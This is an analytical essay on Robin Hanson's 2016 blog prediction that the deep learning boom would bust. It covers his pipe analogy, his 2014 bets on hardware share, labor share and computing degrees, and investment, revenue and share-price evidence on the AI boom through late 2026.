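# Robin Hanson's 2016 prediction "This AI Boom Will Also Bust"

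## What Hanson argued in December 2016

In December 2016 the American economist Robin Hanson published *This AI Boom Will Also Bust*, a post of about a thousand words, on his blog, Overcoming Bias. The post is about deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, which had become the most fashionable technique in computing. Hanson did not dispute that deep learning worked, but he thought it paid off mainly on a small number of very large problems and therefore could not remake the world economy in two decades, as some people hoped it would.

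Hanson had worked in the field himself. According to George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson*, he spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA and now teaches economics at the university. In a 2022 podcast episode, the Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he said he left the University of Chicago for Silicon Valley in 1984, "roughly believing the gushy forecasts in the media" that AI was about to transform jobs and the economy.

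Similar forecasts were common in 2016. In 2012 a deep learning system won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, using more data and computing power than anyone had before, and progress sped up from there, as Jack Clark (2025) recalls in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Commentators on jobs repeatedly cited a 2013 estimate by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University that 47% of US employment was at risk of computerization, "perhaps over the next decade or two".

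Official opinion was more hedged. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), published the same month as Hanson's post, predicted that at least drivers and cashiers would be displaced or have their work restructured. It also acknowledged that AI might have no large new effects on the economy. Hanson's position was therefore within the official range, but at the end with the smallest economic effects.

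### The earlier booms

Hanson had been making a version of this argument for two years. He began with an outside view, a forecast based on how similar past cases turned out rather than on the details of the present one. In *This Time Isn't Different*, a late 2014 post that the blog Afflictor excerpted in *We Remain A Very Long Way From Being Able To Automate All Jobs*, he wrote that people in each boom had announced the end of human work, while machines kept displacing workers at a slow and steady rate. Enthusiasts in 2014 pointed to cheaper hardware, better algorithms and more data, but Hanson replied that most of the earlier booms had those too.

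In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a research group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, he dated the booms more precisely, to the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s (*Conversation with Robin Hanson*). He said the main evidence people offered in each boom was a set of impressive demonstrations.

Some confident forecasts did turn out to be wrong. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making foundation, reviewed old AI forecasts and quoted the mathematician I. J. Good, who guessed in 1959 that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or between 1972 and 1989. In 1964 a group of experts warned of mass displacement by "cybernation" and called for drastic policies in response. Free Systems' *The Cybernation Revolution* concludes that they were badly wrong.

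On the 2022 podcast, Hanson estimated roughly that if people have forecast the same upheaval five times and it has failed to come each time, the chance this time is perhaps no more than one in five. (Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, gives one in seven.) He acknowledged that this is still a substantial chance for an event that would remake the economy. The number of past booms is also uncertain. His list on the podcast differs from the one he gave AI Impacts, and a reader who commented on the 2014 post at Overcoming Bias thought the scares came about once every ten years. With so few cases and no settled count, the outside view is a good reason to discount demonstrations, but it can't settle much more than that.

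### Why fast progress might displace workers slowly

The 2014 post also offered an explanation for why the rate of job loss to machines had hardly changed during decades of exponential improvement in computers. Hanson suggested that jobs differ enormously in how good a machine must be to take them over. If that threshold varies fairly evenly over many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), exponential progress lets machines take over only a small share of jobs each year.

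Suppose, as a hypothetical, that machine ability doubles every two years, so that in twenty years it grows about a thousandfold, or three factors of ten. If the thresholds for all jobs are spread evenly across twenty factors of ten, machines take over three twentieths of jobs in that time, or 15%. If half of all jobs instead sit within a single factor of ten, machines improving at the same pace take over that half in less than seven years once they reach the bottom of the cluster.

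The argument therefore depends on whether a cluster of thresholds lies ahead. Hanson (2015) addressed this in *How To Survive a Robot Uprising*, a review of Martin Ford's book *Rise of the Robots*, which had warned of such a threshold. He argued that computer prices had fallen dramatically for 70 years while the displacement rate held steady, which suggests that the thresholds are evenly spread, and that there was no particular reason to expect a cluster just ahead. The steady rate is evidence about the thresholds machines have already passed, but it is much weaker evidence about those they have not reached, because a cluster would have no visible effect until machines arrived at it. The model also treats ability as a single scale shared by every job, so it does not obviously account for an invention that lowers the threshold for many different jobs at once.

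In the same review, Hanson complained that Frey and Osborne had derived the 47% figure mainly from 70 occupations that they labeled by hand, 30 as automatable and 40 as not, with almost no explanation of how they chose. He called the figure made-up and a poor basis for expecting catastrophe. He still used it in 2016 to represent the size of change that the enthusiasts expected.

Hanson himself expected human-level AI to take a very long time. He had been asking experienced researchers how far their subfield had come in 20 years, as a share of the distance to human-level ability, and a typical answer was 5 to 10%. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. Hanson admitted that the survey was small and informal and might mislead. His view had changed little by 2019, when he told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, perhaps several. He conceded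 that AlphaGo looked like a jump, but no bigger than other jumps in 70 years of computing. He recalled an analysis in which AlphaGo was ahead of the trend by date but on trend after adjusting for its computing power.

In that interview, Hanson explained the belief about tools behind both the timeline and the 2016 post. He said that most of the value of tools lies in the many specific ones and relatively little in the few general ones, and that he expected intelligence to be similar. Asked what would change his mind, he named large single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance.

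### The pipe argument

Hanson opens the 2016 post by imagining an innovation that makes every kind of pipe cheaper to build and maintain. The gains could be comparable to everything the world now spends on pipes, or much larger, and if most of the value of pipes lies in many small uses, most of the gains will come from those uses. He then imagines an innovation that helps only with the very largest pipes. It makes for vivid demonstrations and gets media coverage, but the total gain is probably smaller, because big pipes are a small part of the business.

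Hanson gives no figures, so the ones below are invented. The world spends 100 units a year on pipes, 80 on small ones and 20 on large ones. A general innovation cuts all pipe costs by 30%, while a specialized one cuts costs by 50% but only for large pipes. In the last row, people follow fashion and also use the specialized method on a quarter of small-pipe work, where it raises costs by 30%.

| Innovation | Gain on small pipes | Gain on large pipes | Total |
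|---|---|---|---|
| 30% saving on all pipes | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| 50% saving on large pipes only | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| The same, with misuse on small pipes | −6 | 10 | 4 |

The specialized method is more impressive but produces a third of the gain. Even if it made large pipes free, it would save only 20 units. Somewhat worse misuse, costing 10 units, would wipe out the benefit.

But this result depends on the 80–20 split. If the split were reversed, with 80 units on large pipes, the specialized method would save 40 and beat the general one. The example also counts only savings on pipes that people already use, not uses that nobody would have tried at the old price. Hanson allows that the general innovation could bring much larger gains, but he doesn't allow for this with the specialized one.

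Hanson described machine learning throughout as prediction technology, meaning methods that use data to estimate unknowns such as which customers will leave or what a warehouse will need next month. In his analogy, pipes are prediction problems, and deep learning is the method for large pipes. It suits the largest problems because it does best with plentiful data and needs more skilled staff.

As evidence that most problems are small, Hanson cited his own tweet, the most viral he had written up to then. In it he relayed the view of a "good CS expert" that most firms that think they want advanced AI "really just need linear regression on cleaned-up data". Linear regression is one of the simplest prediction methods and fits a straight-line relation between the known quantities and the unknown one. Hanson reported almost universal agreement from people who see such projects from behind the scenes.

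He then listed obstacles that keep firms from getting more out of their data and that a more powerful algorithm would not remove. Better predictions may do little to improve the decision at hand. The data may be in poor shape, or belong to a department that doesn't want to lose control of it. Using the predictions well might require a larger reorganization, and staff may lack the skills.

In the LessWrong discussion of *This AI Boom Will Also Bust*, one reader who had spent a summer building neural networks agreed with Hanson. The reader reported that nearly all the work went into getting good training data, and that with good data the old method did just as well and was faster. This is one person's experience, and Hanson's own evidence is not much stronger. He relies on an unnamed expert, people who agreed with a tweet, and things he says he hears. He doesn't cite a survey of firms or a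 measured comparison of methods. His evidence is hearsay, though the claim was plausible in 2016 and many practitioners evidently recognized it.

Readers also questioned the premise. When the technology site TechSpot reprinted *This AI boom will also bust*, one commenter objected that AI "is not simply a fancy way to predict things". Another replied that Hanson was writing about business forecasting, where the money was. On LessWrong, someone asked whether the boom would bust or give way to a wave of more general systems that needed less data and supervision. This looks like the best objection anyone made at the time. Hanson's reasoning holds if deep learning remains a specialist's tool that each firm must train on its own large dataset. It applies much less to a system that someone trains once, at great expense, and that everyone else can then use for small jobs, which is roughly what large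 language models later became.

### Fashion, and the signs that were missing

Hanson argued that in ordinary times some firms adopt technology too early and others too late, with no strong reason to expect the errors to lean one way. But when deep learning is in fashion, he thought, managers who don't understand it well push their subordinates to find uses for it. The subordinates comply, "at least in appearance", partly to make themselves and their organization seem more skilled. Firms then give a few big applications a proper trial and use an expensive, unsuitable method on a larger number of small problems, where Hanson expected a net loss on average. He thought this loss might outweigh the gains from the big applications, but he explicitly declined to say whether it did.

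Hanson did want to rule out an overwhelming effect on the world economy, and he reasoned backward from the 47% figure. A technology with that large an effect would create value equal to a substantial fraction of the world economy, and the industry supplying it would take in a similar fraction of world income. The prediction industry of 2016 was tiny, so it would have to grow enormously in a short time. If that growth had begun, Hanson wrote, observers should already see an "awe-inspiring rate of success" in applying the new methods, and huge new revenue streams across many kinds of business. Instead, he heard that in the areas that accounted for most of the value of prediction, most attempts to use deep learning produced less than the old methods would have.

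Hanson later added a sentence, marked as an addition and missing from the TechSpot reprint, saying that the prospect of such growth should also have been raising share prices in the area far more than anyone had seen. This addresses a weakness in the argument. Revenue can lag a technology by years, so low revenue in 2016 didn't rule out high revenue later, but share prices reflect what investors expect. On the 2022 podcast, Hanson explained that even a 5% chance of Google becoming the pivotal company within 20 years could substantially affect its share price. This test depends on how well investors predict growth.

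### Drivers, and half of all jobs

Hanson allowed for exceptions and named self-driving cars as the likely one, because better prediction is valuable enough in driving to justify the most advanced methods, and plenty of the right data exists. But he wrote that even if self-driving vehicles displaced most drivers within a few decades, that would still fall within the historical range of job automation. To clearly exceed that range, automation would have to eliminate another ten occupations of that size in the same period, and even that would not amount to half of all jobs.

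He gave no numbers here either, but statistics from the time allow a check. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1.7 million drivers of heavy trucks and tractor-trailers in May 2016. The Journalist's Resource reported a White House estimate that self-driving vehicles might replace 2 to 3 million truckers, bus drivers and cab drivers. The widest count, from the Commerce Department's *The Employment Impact of Autonomous Vehicles*, was 15.5 million workers in 2015, about one in nine, in occupations that automated vehicles could affect to some degree. That count includes people who drive only as part of other work.

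One in nine implies a workforce of about 140 million, and 47% of that is about 66 million jobs. By the White House figure, drivers hold roughly 2% of all jobs. Drivers and ten more occupations of the same size would total 22 to 33 million jobs, at most a quarter of the workforce, so Hanson's arithmetic holds comfortably. But a commenter on his 2014 post put professional drivers at 5 to 6 million, and eleven occupations that large would total 55 to 66 million jobs, close to the Frey and Osborne number. The same commenter pointed out that losing only a handful of such professions could push unemployment above its level in the Great Depression. Hanson's comparison does not account for the fact that automation can eliminate far fewer than half of all jobs and still be a catastrophe for the people who hold them.

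Frey and Osborne wrote of jobs "at risk". Hanson argues against a stronger claim, that half of all jobs would be automated in two decades, though many people took Frey and Osborne's estimate to mean this.

### What "bust" could mean

The word "bust" occurs twice in the post, in the title and in the last sentence. In the title, Hanson predicts without qualification that this boom will bust, as the earlier ones did. In the last sentence, he writes that it "must soon bust" to the extent that it rests on such grand hopes (he typed "homes"). Readers have interpreted the prediction in at least three ways, and how it should be judged depends a good deal on the interpretation.

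In the everyday sense, a bust is a collapse in enthusiasm and investment, and the "also" in the title points to this sense. On the podcast, Hanson described a boom as a time when money goes into firms, students move into computer science and the press runs excited articles, so a bust would be the reverse. He added that a lot of work went on even in the low periods. In 2022 he believed that the 2010s boom had already peaked.

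**The hope of automating half of all jobs in two decades will fail.** Nearly all of the reasoning in the post supports this claim. It is also the only claim with something like a deadline, which is December 2036 if the two decades start from the post, or 2033 if they start from Frey and Osborne's paper.

Hanson says explicitly that deep learning's total effect on the economy will be limited, because the technology is useful mainly on rare big problems. He doesn't quantify "limited." The post's only benchmark is remaking the world economy, and a technology could fall well short of that and still be among the most valuable of its time.

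None of these implies the others. Investors can profit from a few large applications and keep investing even if the grand hope of automating half of all jobs fails. A technology can also have a large effect despite a crash in investment. Internet shares collapsed in 2000, but the internet went on to reorganize much of retail and the media.

The conditional makes the investment claim especially hard to pin down. If only part of the boom rested on grand hopes, only that part had to disappear, and a defender could say that whatever survived had rested on something else. Hanson didn't specify how far funding, share prices or interest would have to fall, and he gave no date beyond "soon". The bets he offered in late 2014 in *AI Boom Bet Offers* (Hanson, 2014) were more exact, with numerical thresholds, stated odds and an end date of 2025, but the 2016 post doesn't mention them.

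## The bets and how they were settled

Hanson made no bet in the 2016 post, so he should be scored on the bets he offered in late 2014. Elon Musk had just warned that AI could produce something seriously dangerous within five years, or ten at most. Hanson saw this as another claim that this time was different, and offered to bet against it with a deadline of 2025, about when Musk's ten years would end.

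### What he offered, and why

Hanson wanted official statistics that would have to change if machines were about to take over many more jobs. He reasoned that firms would then want far more software to do the work. Because software needs computers to run on, demand for hardware would rise with it (economists call such goods complements), and hardware should make up a growing share of the economy.

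Hanson explained his other measures less fully. If machines replace workers, more income should go to the machines' owners, and labor's share should fall. A boom in software should also draw students into computing. He conceded that it would be better to bet on software demand directly, and on world figures instead of American ones, but he thought such statistics were hard to find.

| Offer, for 2025 | Figures Hanson cited | Odds against | Break-even chance | Known taker |
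|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and electronics hardware above 5% of the US economy | 2.3% in 1997, 1.56% in 2012 | 20-1 | 4.8% | @harryh, for $50 |
| US labor share below 40% | Down from 64% to 58% in a decade | 12-1 | 7.7% | Chris Hallquist, for $100 |
| Computer science and engineering above 15% of US college majors | 9.7% in 1980, 7.9% in 2010 | 8-1 | 11.1% | None recorded |
| More than 200,000 US computer science majors | 59,000 in 2003, 43,000 in 2010 | 10-1 | 9.1% | None recorded |

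Hallquist, a blogger, put up $100 against Hanson's $1,200. The hardware offer had no takers when Hanson first published it, but on December 9 he added that a Twitter user, @harryh, had accepted it for $50. At 20-1, Hanson presumably stood to lose $1,000. Another user, Sam (@sflicht), then offered the same bet at 30-1 to as many as five people.

The break-even column shows the probability above which the bet is no longer worth offering. At 20-1, Hanson collects $1 if hardware stays at or below 5% and pays $20 if it doesn't. If the chance of crossing the threshold is *p*, his expected gain is (1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 1 − 21*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 1/21, or 4.8%. The same calculation gives 1/13, or 7.7%, for the Hallquist bet and 1/31, or 3.2%, for Sam's offer.

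These are upper limits on the chance Hanson gave himself of losing. He may have thought it was 1% and offered only the odds needed to attract a taker. His limits should have been a little lower than the table suggests, because a winner doesn't always get paid. If he thought he had only an even chance of collecting from Hallquist, he needed to think the chance of losing was below 4%. With a total of $150 to win over ten years, publicity may have mattered to him as much as the money.

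The odds are even weaker evidence of what the people on the other side believed. Neither taker had to believe that mass automation was coming. Hallquist only had to think that labor share had a better than one in thirteen chance of falling below 40%, for any reason.

### Hardware

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Economic Analysis measures the hardware industry by its value added, which is the value of manufacturers' output minus the cost of the materials and components they buy. In the bureau's *Gross Domestic Product* series for computer and electronic products, this was $195.3 billion in 1997 and $299.8 billion in 2024. Dividing the 1997 figure by that year's GDP of about $8.6 trillion gives Hanson's 2.3%, so he almost certainly had this measure in mind.

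Hardware makers' share of the economy shrank over the life of the bet. In 2014 they added $231.5 billion, or 1.3%, to a GDP of $17.6 trillion (the GDP total is from the federal table *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry, value added, in current dollars* (2025)). By 2024 their share was about 1%, judging by DBnomics' *Gross Domestic Product by Major Type of Product*, a copy of the national accounts that lists final sales of $30.7 trillion for 2025. To reach 5% of an economy that size, they would have needed to add about $1.5 trillion, five times what they did.

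Growth in 2025 was also too small for @harryh to win the bet. US factories increased their output of computer and electronic products by only about 0.5% in volume that year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Real Sectoral Output for Manufacturing*.

One official figure above 5% could easily be confused with Hanson's. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Value Added by Industry* puts the information sector at 5.6% of GDP at the end of 2025, barely changed from 5.5% a year earlier. But that sector covers software publishing, telecommunications, broadcasting and film, and excludes hardware manufacturing.

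### Labor share

Hanson used the Bureau of Labor Statistics' labor share, the percentage of output paid to workers as compensation, including employers' contributions to benefits. Fortune (2026) reported a first estimate of 53.8% for the third quarter of 2025, then the lowest since the series began in 1947. The bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) shows the share at a new low of 53.0% a year later.

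By late 2025, labor share had fallen about four points from the 58% that Hanson cited, but Hallquist needed it to fall 18. Statisticians revise these figures, so a difference of a few tenths of a point between releases means little, but no plausible revision would close a gap of 13 points. The fall was also slower than in the decade before the bet, when labor share dropped six points by Hanson's account and deep learning was hardly in commercial use.

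Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) gives a lower number. It uses Commerce Department figures for pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income, and finds 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. Hanson would have won on either measure, and different definitions probably explain most of the gap between 49.6% and 53.0%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves out government, nonprofit institutions and owner-occupied housing, and it adds an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own labor.

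### Degrees

Computing degrees came closer to a threshold than hardware did. The National Student Clearinghouse, which collects enrollment and degree records from US colleges, counted 51,696 bachelor's graduates in computer and information sciences in 2013–14 and 112,720 in 2022–23. If that growth of about 9% a year had continued, there would have been roughly 134,000 in 2024–25. Reaching 200,000 would have required 77% growth over those two years.

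This assumes that "majors" means graduates. Hanson's offer doesn't define the word, but the assumption is fairly safe because he compared his figure of 43,000 for 2010 with a total of 1,716,000 graduates. If "majors" meant enrolled students, he would have lost. The Computing Research Association (CRA) counted about 150,000 students enrolled in computer science bachelor's programs in 2025 at just the departments it surveyed, and a country that produces over 110,000 computing graduates a year must have well over 200,000 students working toward a degree.

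The offer on computer science and engineering combined is harder to judge from the computing count. Hanson's figures imply about 93,000 engineering graduates in 2010. Even if the total number of graduates had not grown since then, engineering would have had to reach about 145,000, an increase of more than half, for the two fields together to pass 15%. The total has grown, so engineering would have needed even more graduates. Nobody took this bet, but Hanson probably would have won it too.

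### Collecting

On January 1, 2025, Hanson added a line to the post saying he had won the bet but that Hallquist was "nowhere to be found". The date suggests that he read "by 2025" as the start of that year. Extending the deadline to the end of December 2025 would not have changed the result, nor would counting the labor figures up to the third quarter of 2026. Hanson's note doesn't mention @harryh's $50.

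### How much the wins prove

Hanson set thresholds that only large changes would meet. Hardware had to more than triple its share of the economy, to over twice the highest figure he cited. Labor share had to fall three times as fast as it had in a decade that he already called a clear break from the trend. The bets therefore distinguish a rapid takeover of jobs from milder outcomes, but do very little to distinguish among those milder outcomes.

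Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone in 2014 gave a 60% chance to business as usual, 30% to moderate automation and 10% to a very rapid takeover, and thought Hanson had a 99%, 97% and 30% chance of winning in those respective cases. After he wins, Bayes' rule changes the probabilities of the three cases to 65%, 32% and 3%. The rapid takeover is now about a third as likely as before, but business as usual is still about twice as likely as moderate automation.

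The hardware measure also tracks spending, whereas Hanson argued that the *quantity* of hardware people buy should rise. If the price of computing halves and people buy twice as much of it, its share of GDP doesn't change. That share fell by about a third between 1997 and 2012, even as the commercial internet arrived and computers spread into nearly every business, so it is a weak way to detect the next wave of software.

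The measure also counts what Americans produce, although Hanson's argument was about what they buy. When a US firm fills a data center with servers from Asian factories, those servers add nothing to the output of American hardware makers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Sectoral Output for Manufacturing* shows US factories producing only $21.0 billion of computers and peripheral equipment in 2025, a year in which the largest American technology firms spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers and other capital. A measure of purchases would have captured this building boom, which Hanson's measure missed, but he would probably still have won because his threshold of $1.5 trillion was several times what those firms spent.

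Labor share has the opposite weakness, because it responds to many things besides automation. Hanson said in 2014 that he did not attribute the earlier fall mainly to automation, and that the share might keep falling for the same other reasons. The change in labor share is roughly the growth in hourly pay, minus the growth in output per hour, minus the rise in the price of that output. In August 2026, for example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that in the second quarter hourly pay grew at an annual rate of 2.7%, output per hour at 1.4% and prices at 7.0%. About 75% of the decline in labor share therefore came from prices rising faster than pay, and only about 25% from workers producing more per hour, which is where automation would normally show up. The November release revised pay growth up to 4.0% and productivity growth up to 2.1%. Automation could also leave labor share unchanged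 if displaced workers found other jobs at similar pay.

The deadline is a problem for all four measures, especially degrees. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which introduced large language models to the general public, in November 2022, about two years before Hanson declared victory. A student who chose computing because of it would have started college in the fall of 2023 at the earliest and would normally graduate in 2027. The doubling of computing degrees therefore reflects students' response to the boom Hanson was writing about in 2014 and 2016. It's not clear whether the newer boom will raise or lower the number of degrees, because software that writes software could discourage students from studying computing.

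Hardware and labor share provide better evidence, since both can be tracked past the deadline and neither has come near its threshold. They are decent evidence against the view that machines would take over most work by the mid-2020s, but they don't show that AI went bust. Hanson would have won whether investment in AI collapsed or kept climbing, as long as most income still went to workers and Americans still made few of their own computers. A bet on a bust needs measures that would fall in one. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus tied their bet to revenue at the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia.

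In 2025 a reader of Hanson's blog suggested a new bet, on the unemployment rate or AI's economic impact at the end of the decade. Hanson replied that he would bet on neither going far outside its usual range. He didn't name odds or a stake, or define "far", so nobody could hold him to it yet. With those details filled in, the bet would be a harder test than the one he passed. He would have won Hallquist's $100 even with a labor share of 45%, which would have been extraordinary. In the new bet, an unemployment rate well above anything in the postwar record would count against him, and there would be until 2030 for language models to cause it.

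## Did the boom bust? Investment, revenue and business use

Investors cut back sharply on AI once after December 2016, but investment stayed far above its 2016 level. If the boom had gone bust in the everyday sense, they should have pulled their money out.

### Investment since 2016

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the total yearly investment in AI companies worldwide, counting takeovers, minority stakes, private funding rounds and share listings.

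| Year | Investment, $ billion | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 33.8 | +33% |
| 2017 | 53.7 | +59% |
| 2018 | 79.6 | +48% |
| 2019 | 103.3 | +30% |
| 2020 | 221.9 | +115% |
| 2021 | 360.7 | +63% |
| 2022 | 253.3 | −30% |
| 2023 | 201.0 | −21% |
| 2024 | 253.0 | +26% |
| 2025 | 581.7 | +130% |

When Hanson said in 2022 that the boom had already peaked, the total was falling. By 2023 it was 44% below its 2021 peak, but still about six times the 2016 figure. In 2025 it passed the 2021 peak by more than 50%.

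More than half of the drop came from takeovers, which fell by $93 billion. Private funding rounds, in which investors back new companies more directly, fell by 28%. Interest rates were rising at the time, and venture investors were cutting back in most other industries too, so the slump is weak evidence that AI in particular had disappointed them.

The figures don't fit very well with one possible defense of Hanson, that the boom he wrote about ended in 2022 and language models then started a different one. Companies working on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, took $170.9 billion of the $344.7 billion in private AI funding in 2025. The remaining $173.8 billion was more than all private AI funding in any earlier year. Some of that remainder surely paid for data centers that run language models, so it's hard to tell how much went to the older kind of deep learning.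 Besides, Hanson's prediction was about deep learning, which includes language models.

In 2019 the investor and blogger Peter McCluskey estimated a 10% chance that AI would clearly decline over the next five years or so, a 40% chance that it clearly wouldn't, and a 50% chance that the answer would be ambiguous. He partly agreed with Hanson, because he thought many companies were looking into AI with no plan to do more than simple statistics could. He guessed that this small bubble had peaked. But Microsoft had just invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which didn't fit any pattern he knew.

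Investment in 2024 was about two and a half times its 2019 level, but it fell by almost half in between. Comparing only those two years clearly shows no decline, though someone who looks at the whole period could fairly call the result ambiguous.

McCluskey also reported at first that Hanson had predicted a 20% cut in staff at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, within a year. Hanson corrected him, explaining that the conference organizers had asked each speaker for a question the audience could forecast. He chose this one because people could check the answer in a year and it related to the rest of his talk. McCluskey thought Hanson had implied a chance of at least 50% but couldn't recall a clear statement, so this shouldn't count as a failed prediction.

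### A bet on a crash

In 2025, Remmelt and Marcus bet on whether a crash would happen by the end of 2026. They defined a crash as at least two of three revenue figures falling below fixed thresholds. Remmelt wins $25,000 if that happens and otherwise pays Marcus $5,000.

The latest figures are nowhere near those lines. OpenAI's quarterly revenue first reached $10 billion in the three months to September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic told investors that it took in $16.8 billion over the same months, according to Dina's *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (2026). Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to October 25 was $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centers, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

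| Measure | Crash line | Latest quarter | Latest quarter as a multiple of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI revenue | $1.6 billion a year | $10 billion | 6 |
| Anthropic revenue | $400 million a year | $16.8 billion | 42 |
| Nvidia data center revenue | $8.5 billion a quarter | $107.6 billion | 13 |

Each of the two AI developers takes in many times its full-year threshold in a single quarter. Remmelt could also win on 2025 revenue, but OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 alone was more than $3 billion. Because OpenAI and Nvidia are both far above their thresholds, he can't meet two of the three conditions, barring an extraordinary restatement of their accounts.

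Remmelt needed a one-in-six chance of winning to break even. He lowered his estimate to about one in four, and later to one in eight, which gave him an expected loss of $1,250. Marcus had estimated the chance at around 4%.

But the bet is a poor test of what Remmelt expected. He thought investors would probably pull out while most customers kept paying for their subscriptions, yet the bet required revenue to fall by at least half, as a reader pointed out. He and Marcus had discussed investment measures, such as Anthropic's valuation falling below $30 billion, but settled on revenue, partly because Marcus wanted to avoid measures that interest rates or tariffs could affect. Remmelt would have lost on Anthropic's valuation too. The company listed its shares in November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It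 Desperately Needs Growth*.

### Revenue, costs and the share falls of 2026

Hanson wrote in 2016 that if deep learning were about to transform the economy, people should already be seeing huge new revenue streams. No such streams were visible then, but they are now. Anthropic reported a run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, of $81 billion as of October 31, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reported that OpenAI's run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of November. The two companies calculate revenue differently, so their combined total of about $130 billion a year is only a rough figure. That is a large industry, but it is less than half a percent of the size of the US economy, and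 Hanson's benchmark was a substantial fraction of the world economy.

Landymore puts OpenAI's operating loss for the last quarter at $13.5 billion, which means the company spent about $2.35 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic told investors it was profitable on an adjusted basis, but it has purchase and lease commitments of $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, or roughly $108 billion a year, compared with an annual revenue run rate of $81 billion. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing or raising money to meet its existing commitments.

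Nvidia's sales don't settle whether the boom has bust either, because they are other companies' costs. Its data center revenue last quarter was about four times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia has many other customers, so the ratio is only suggestive. But if the buyers of its chips can't earn enough from them, Nvidia's revenue will fall later, and a record quarter today is little evidence that it won't.

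EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) calls this a profitability bust, in which a technology brings real gains but its builders don't earn enough from them to recover their investment. It distinguishes this from dashed expectations, in which the technology has little effect on the wider economy for years, as with the railroads and the early internet. Hanson's argument implies dashed expectations. But in late 2026 profitability looks like the weaker point, and a profitability bust could come even if he was wrong about how useful deep learning is.

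Share prices fell sharply in the autumn. In early October, doubts about OpenAI's revenue unsettled the market for AI shares, according to Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI’s $20bn?* (2026). Nvidia's shares fell about 13% after its record results, as AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026) notes, though the company was also dealing with an accounting investigation and a change of leadership. On December 4, Nvidia's shares fell another 8%, and shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12%.

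The trigger that day was a report that the run rate of OpenAI, one of the two leading developers, had not grown in two months and was about 20% below the company's own expectations. But Anthropic's shares were roughly flat the same day and 45% above their listing price, so investors were at least partly choosing between AI companies.

The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell almost 80% in the two and a half years after the dot-com peak in March 2000. The falls of 2026 could be the start of something similar or an ordinary correction, and two months of prices aren't enough to tell which. Even if a crash follows, it would be generous to credit the 2016 post with predicting it. Hanson wrote "soon", and a crash in 2027 would come more than ten years later, in a boom built on products that didn't exist in 2016.

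### One model for many small jobs

Hanson's case for a limited effect depended on deep learning being a tool for rare prediction problems with plenty of data, which he compared to large pipes. This was a fair description in 2016. A firm that wanted a neural network for a task usually had to collect and label thousands of examples and pay specialists to train the network. It then had to repeat much of that work for the next task.

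The developer of a large language model, rather than each customer, pays upfront for training. It trains the model once, at enormous cost, on text about a wide range of subjects. A customer then describes a task in ordinary language, perhaps with a few examples, and pays a small fee for each use. The developer recovers the training cost across all its customers, so no single task has to justify it.

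Suppose a task costs *S* to set up and *c* each time the machine does it, and each use is worth *v*. The task is worth automating when the number of uses, *n*, satisfies *n*(*v* − *c*) > *S*. To use invented numbers, if each use is worth 50 cents, a custom network that costs $200,000 to set up and one cent per use pays off after about 408,000 uses. A language model that costs $200 in staff time to set up and two cents per use pays off after about 417, so it is worth using for tasks done about a thousandth as often.

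But the fee is often the smallest part of *c*. If a person must spend 40 cents' worth of time checking each answer, the break-even point rises to 2,500 uses, and at 48 cents or more the task never pays. The obstacles inside firms that Hanson listed also remain. So language models weaken his premise about the *size* of suitable problems much more than his account of why companies struggle to benefit.

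People have found small uses for generative AI. Stanford HAI estimates that it reached about 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. But its value to users is very uneven. In a study summarized by Stanford HAI, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked American users how much they would have to be paid to give up all such tools for a month. In early 2026 the average was $125 and the median was only $11.40, because a minority value the tools very highly. Hanson could reasonably cite this as a sign that the gains are concentrated, although the study shows concentration among people, and he was writing about concentration among problems.

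### Ordinary business tables

Hanson's viral tweet made a narrower claim, about the tables of customers, orders and payments from which most firms make predictions. Deep learning did badly on such data for years. Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?*, compared methods on 45 datasets. Collections of decision trees, which predict by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to each row, beat neural networks on medium-sized tables of around 10,000 rows. Trees are more sophisticated than the linear regression in the tweet, but they are cheap to run and long established. Hanson's advice to distrust the fashionable method was still good for this kind of work six years after his post.

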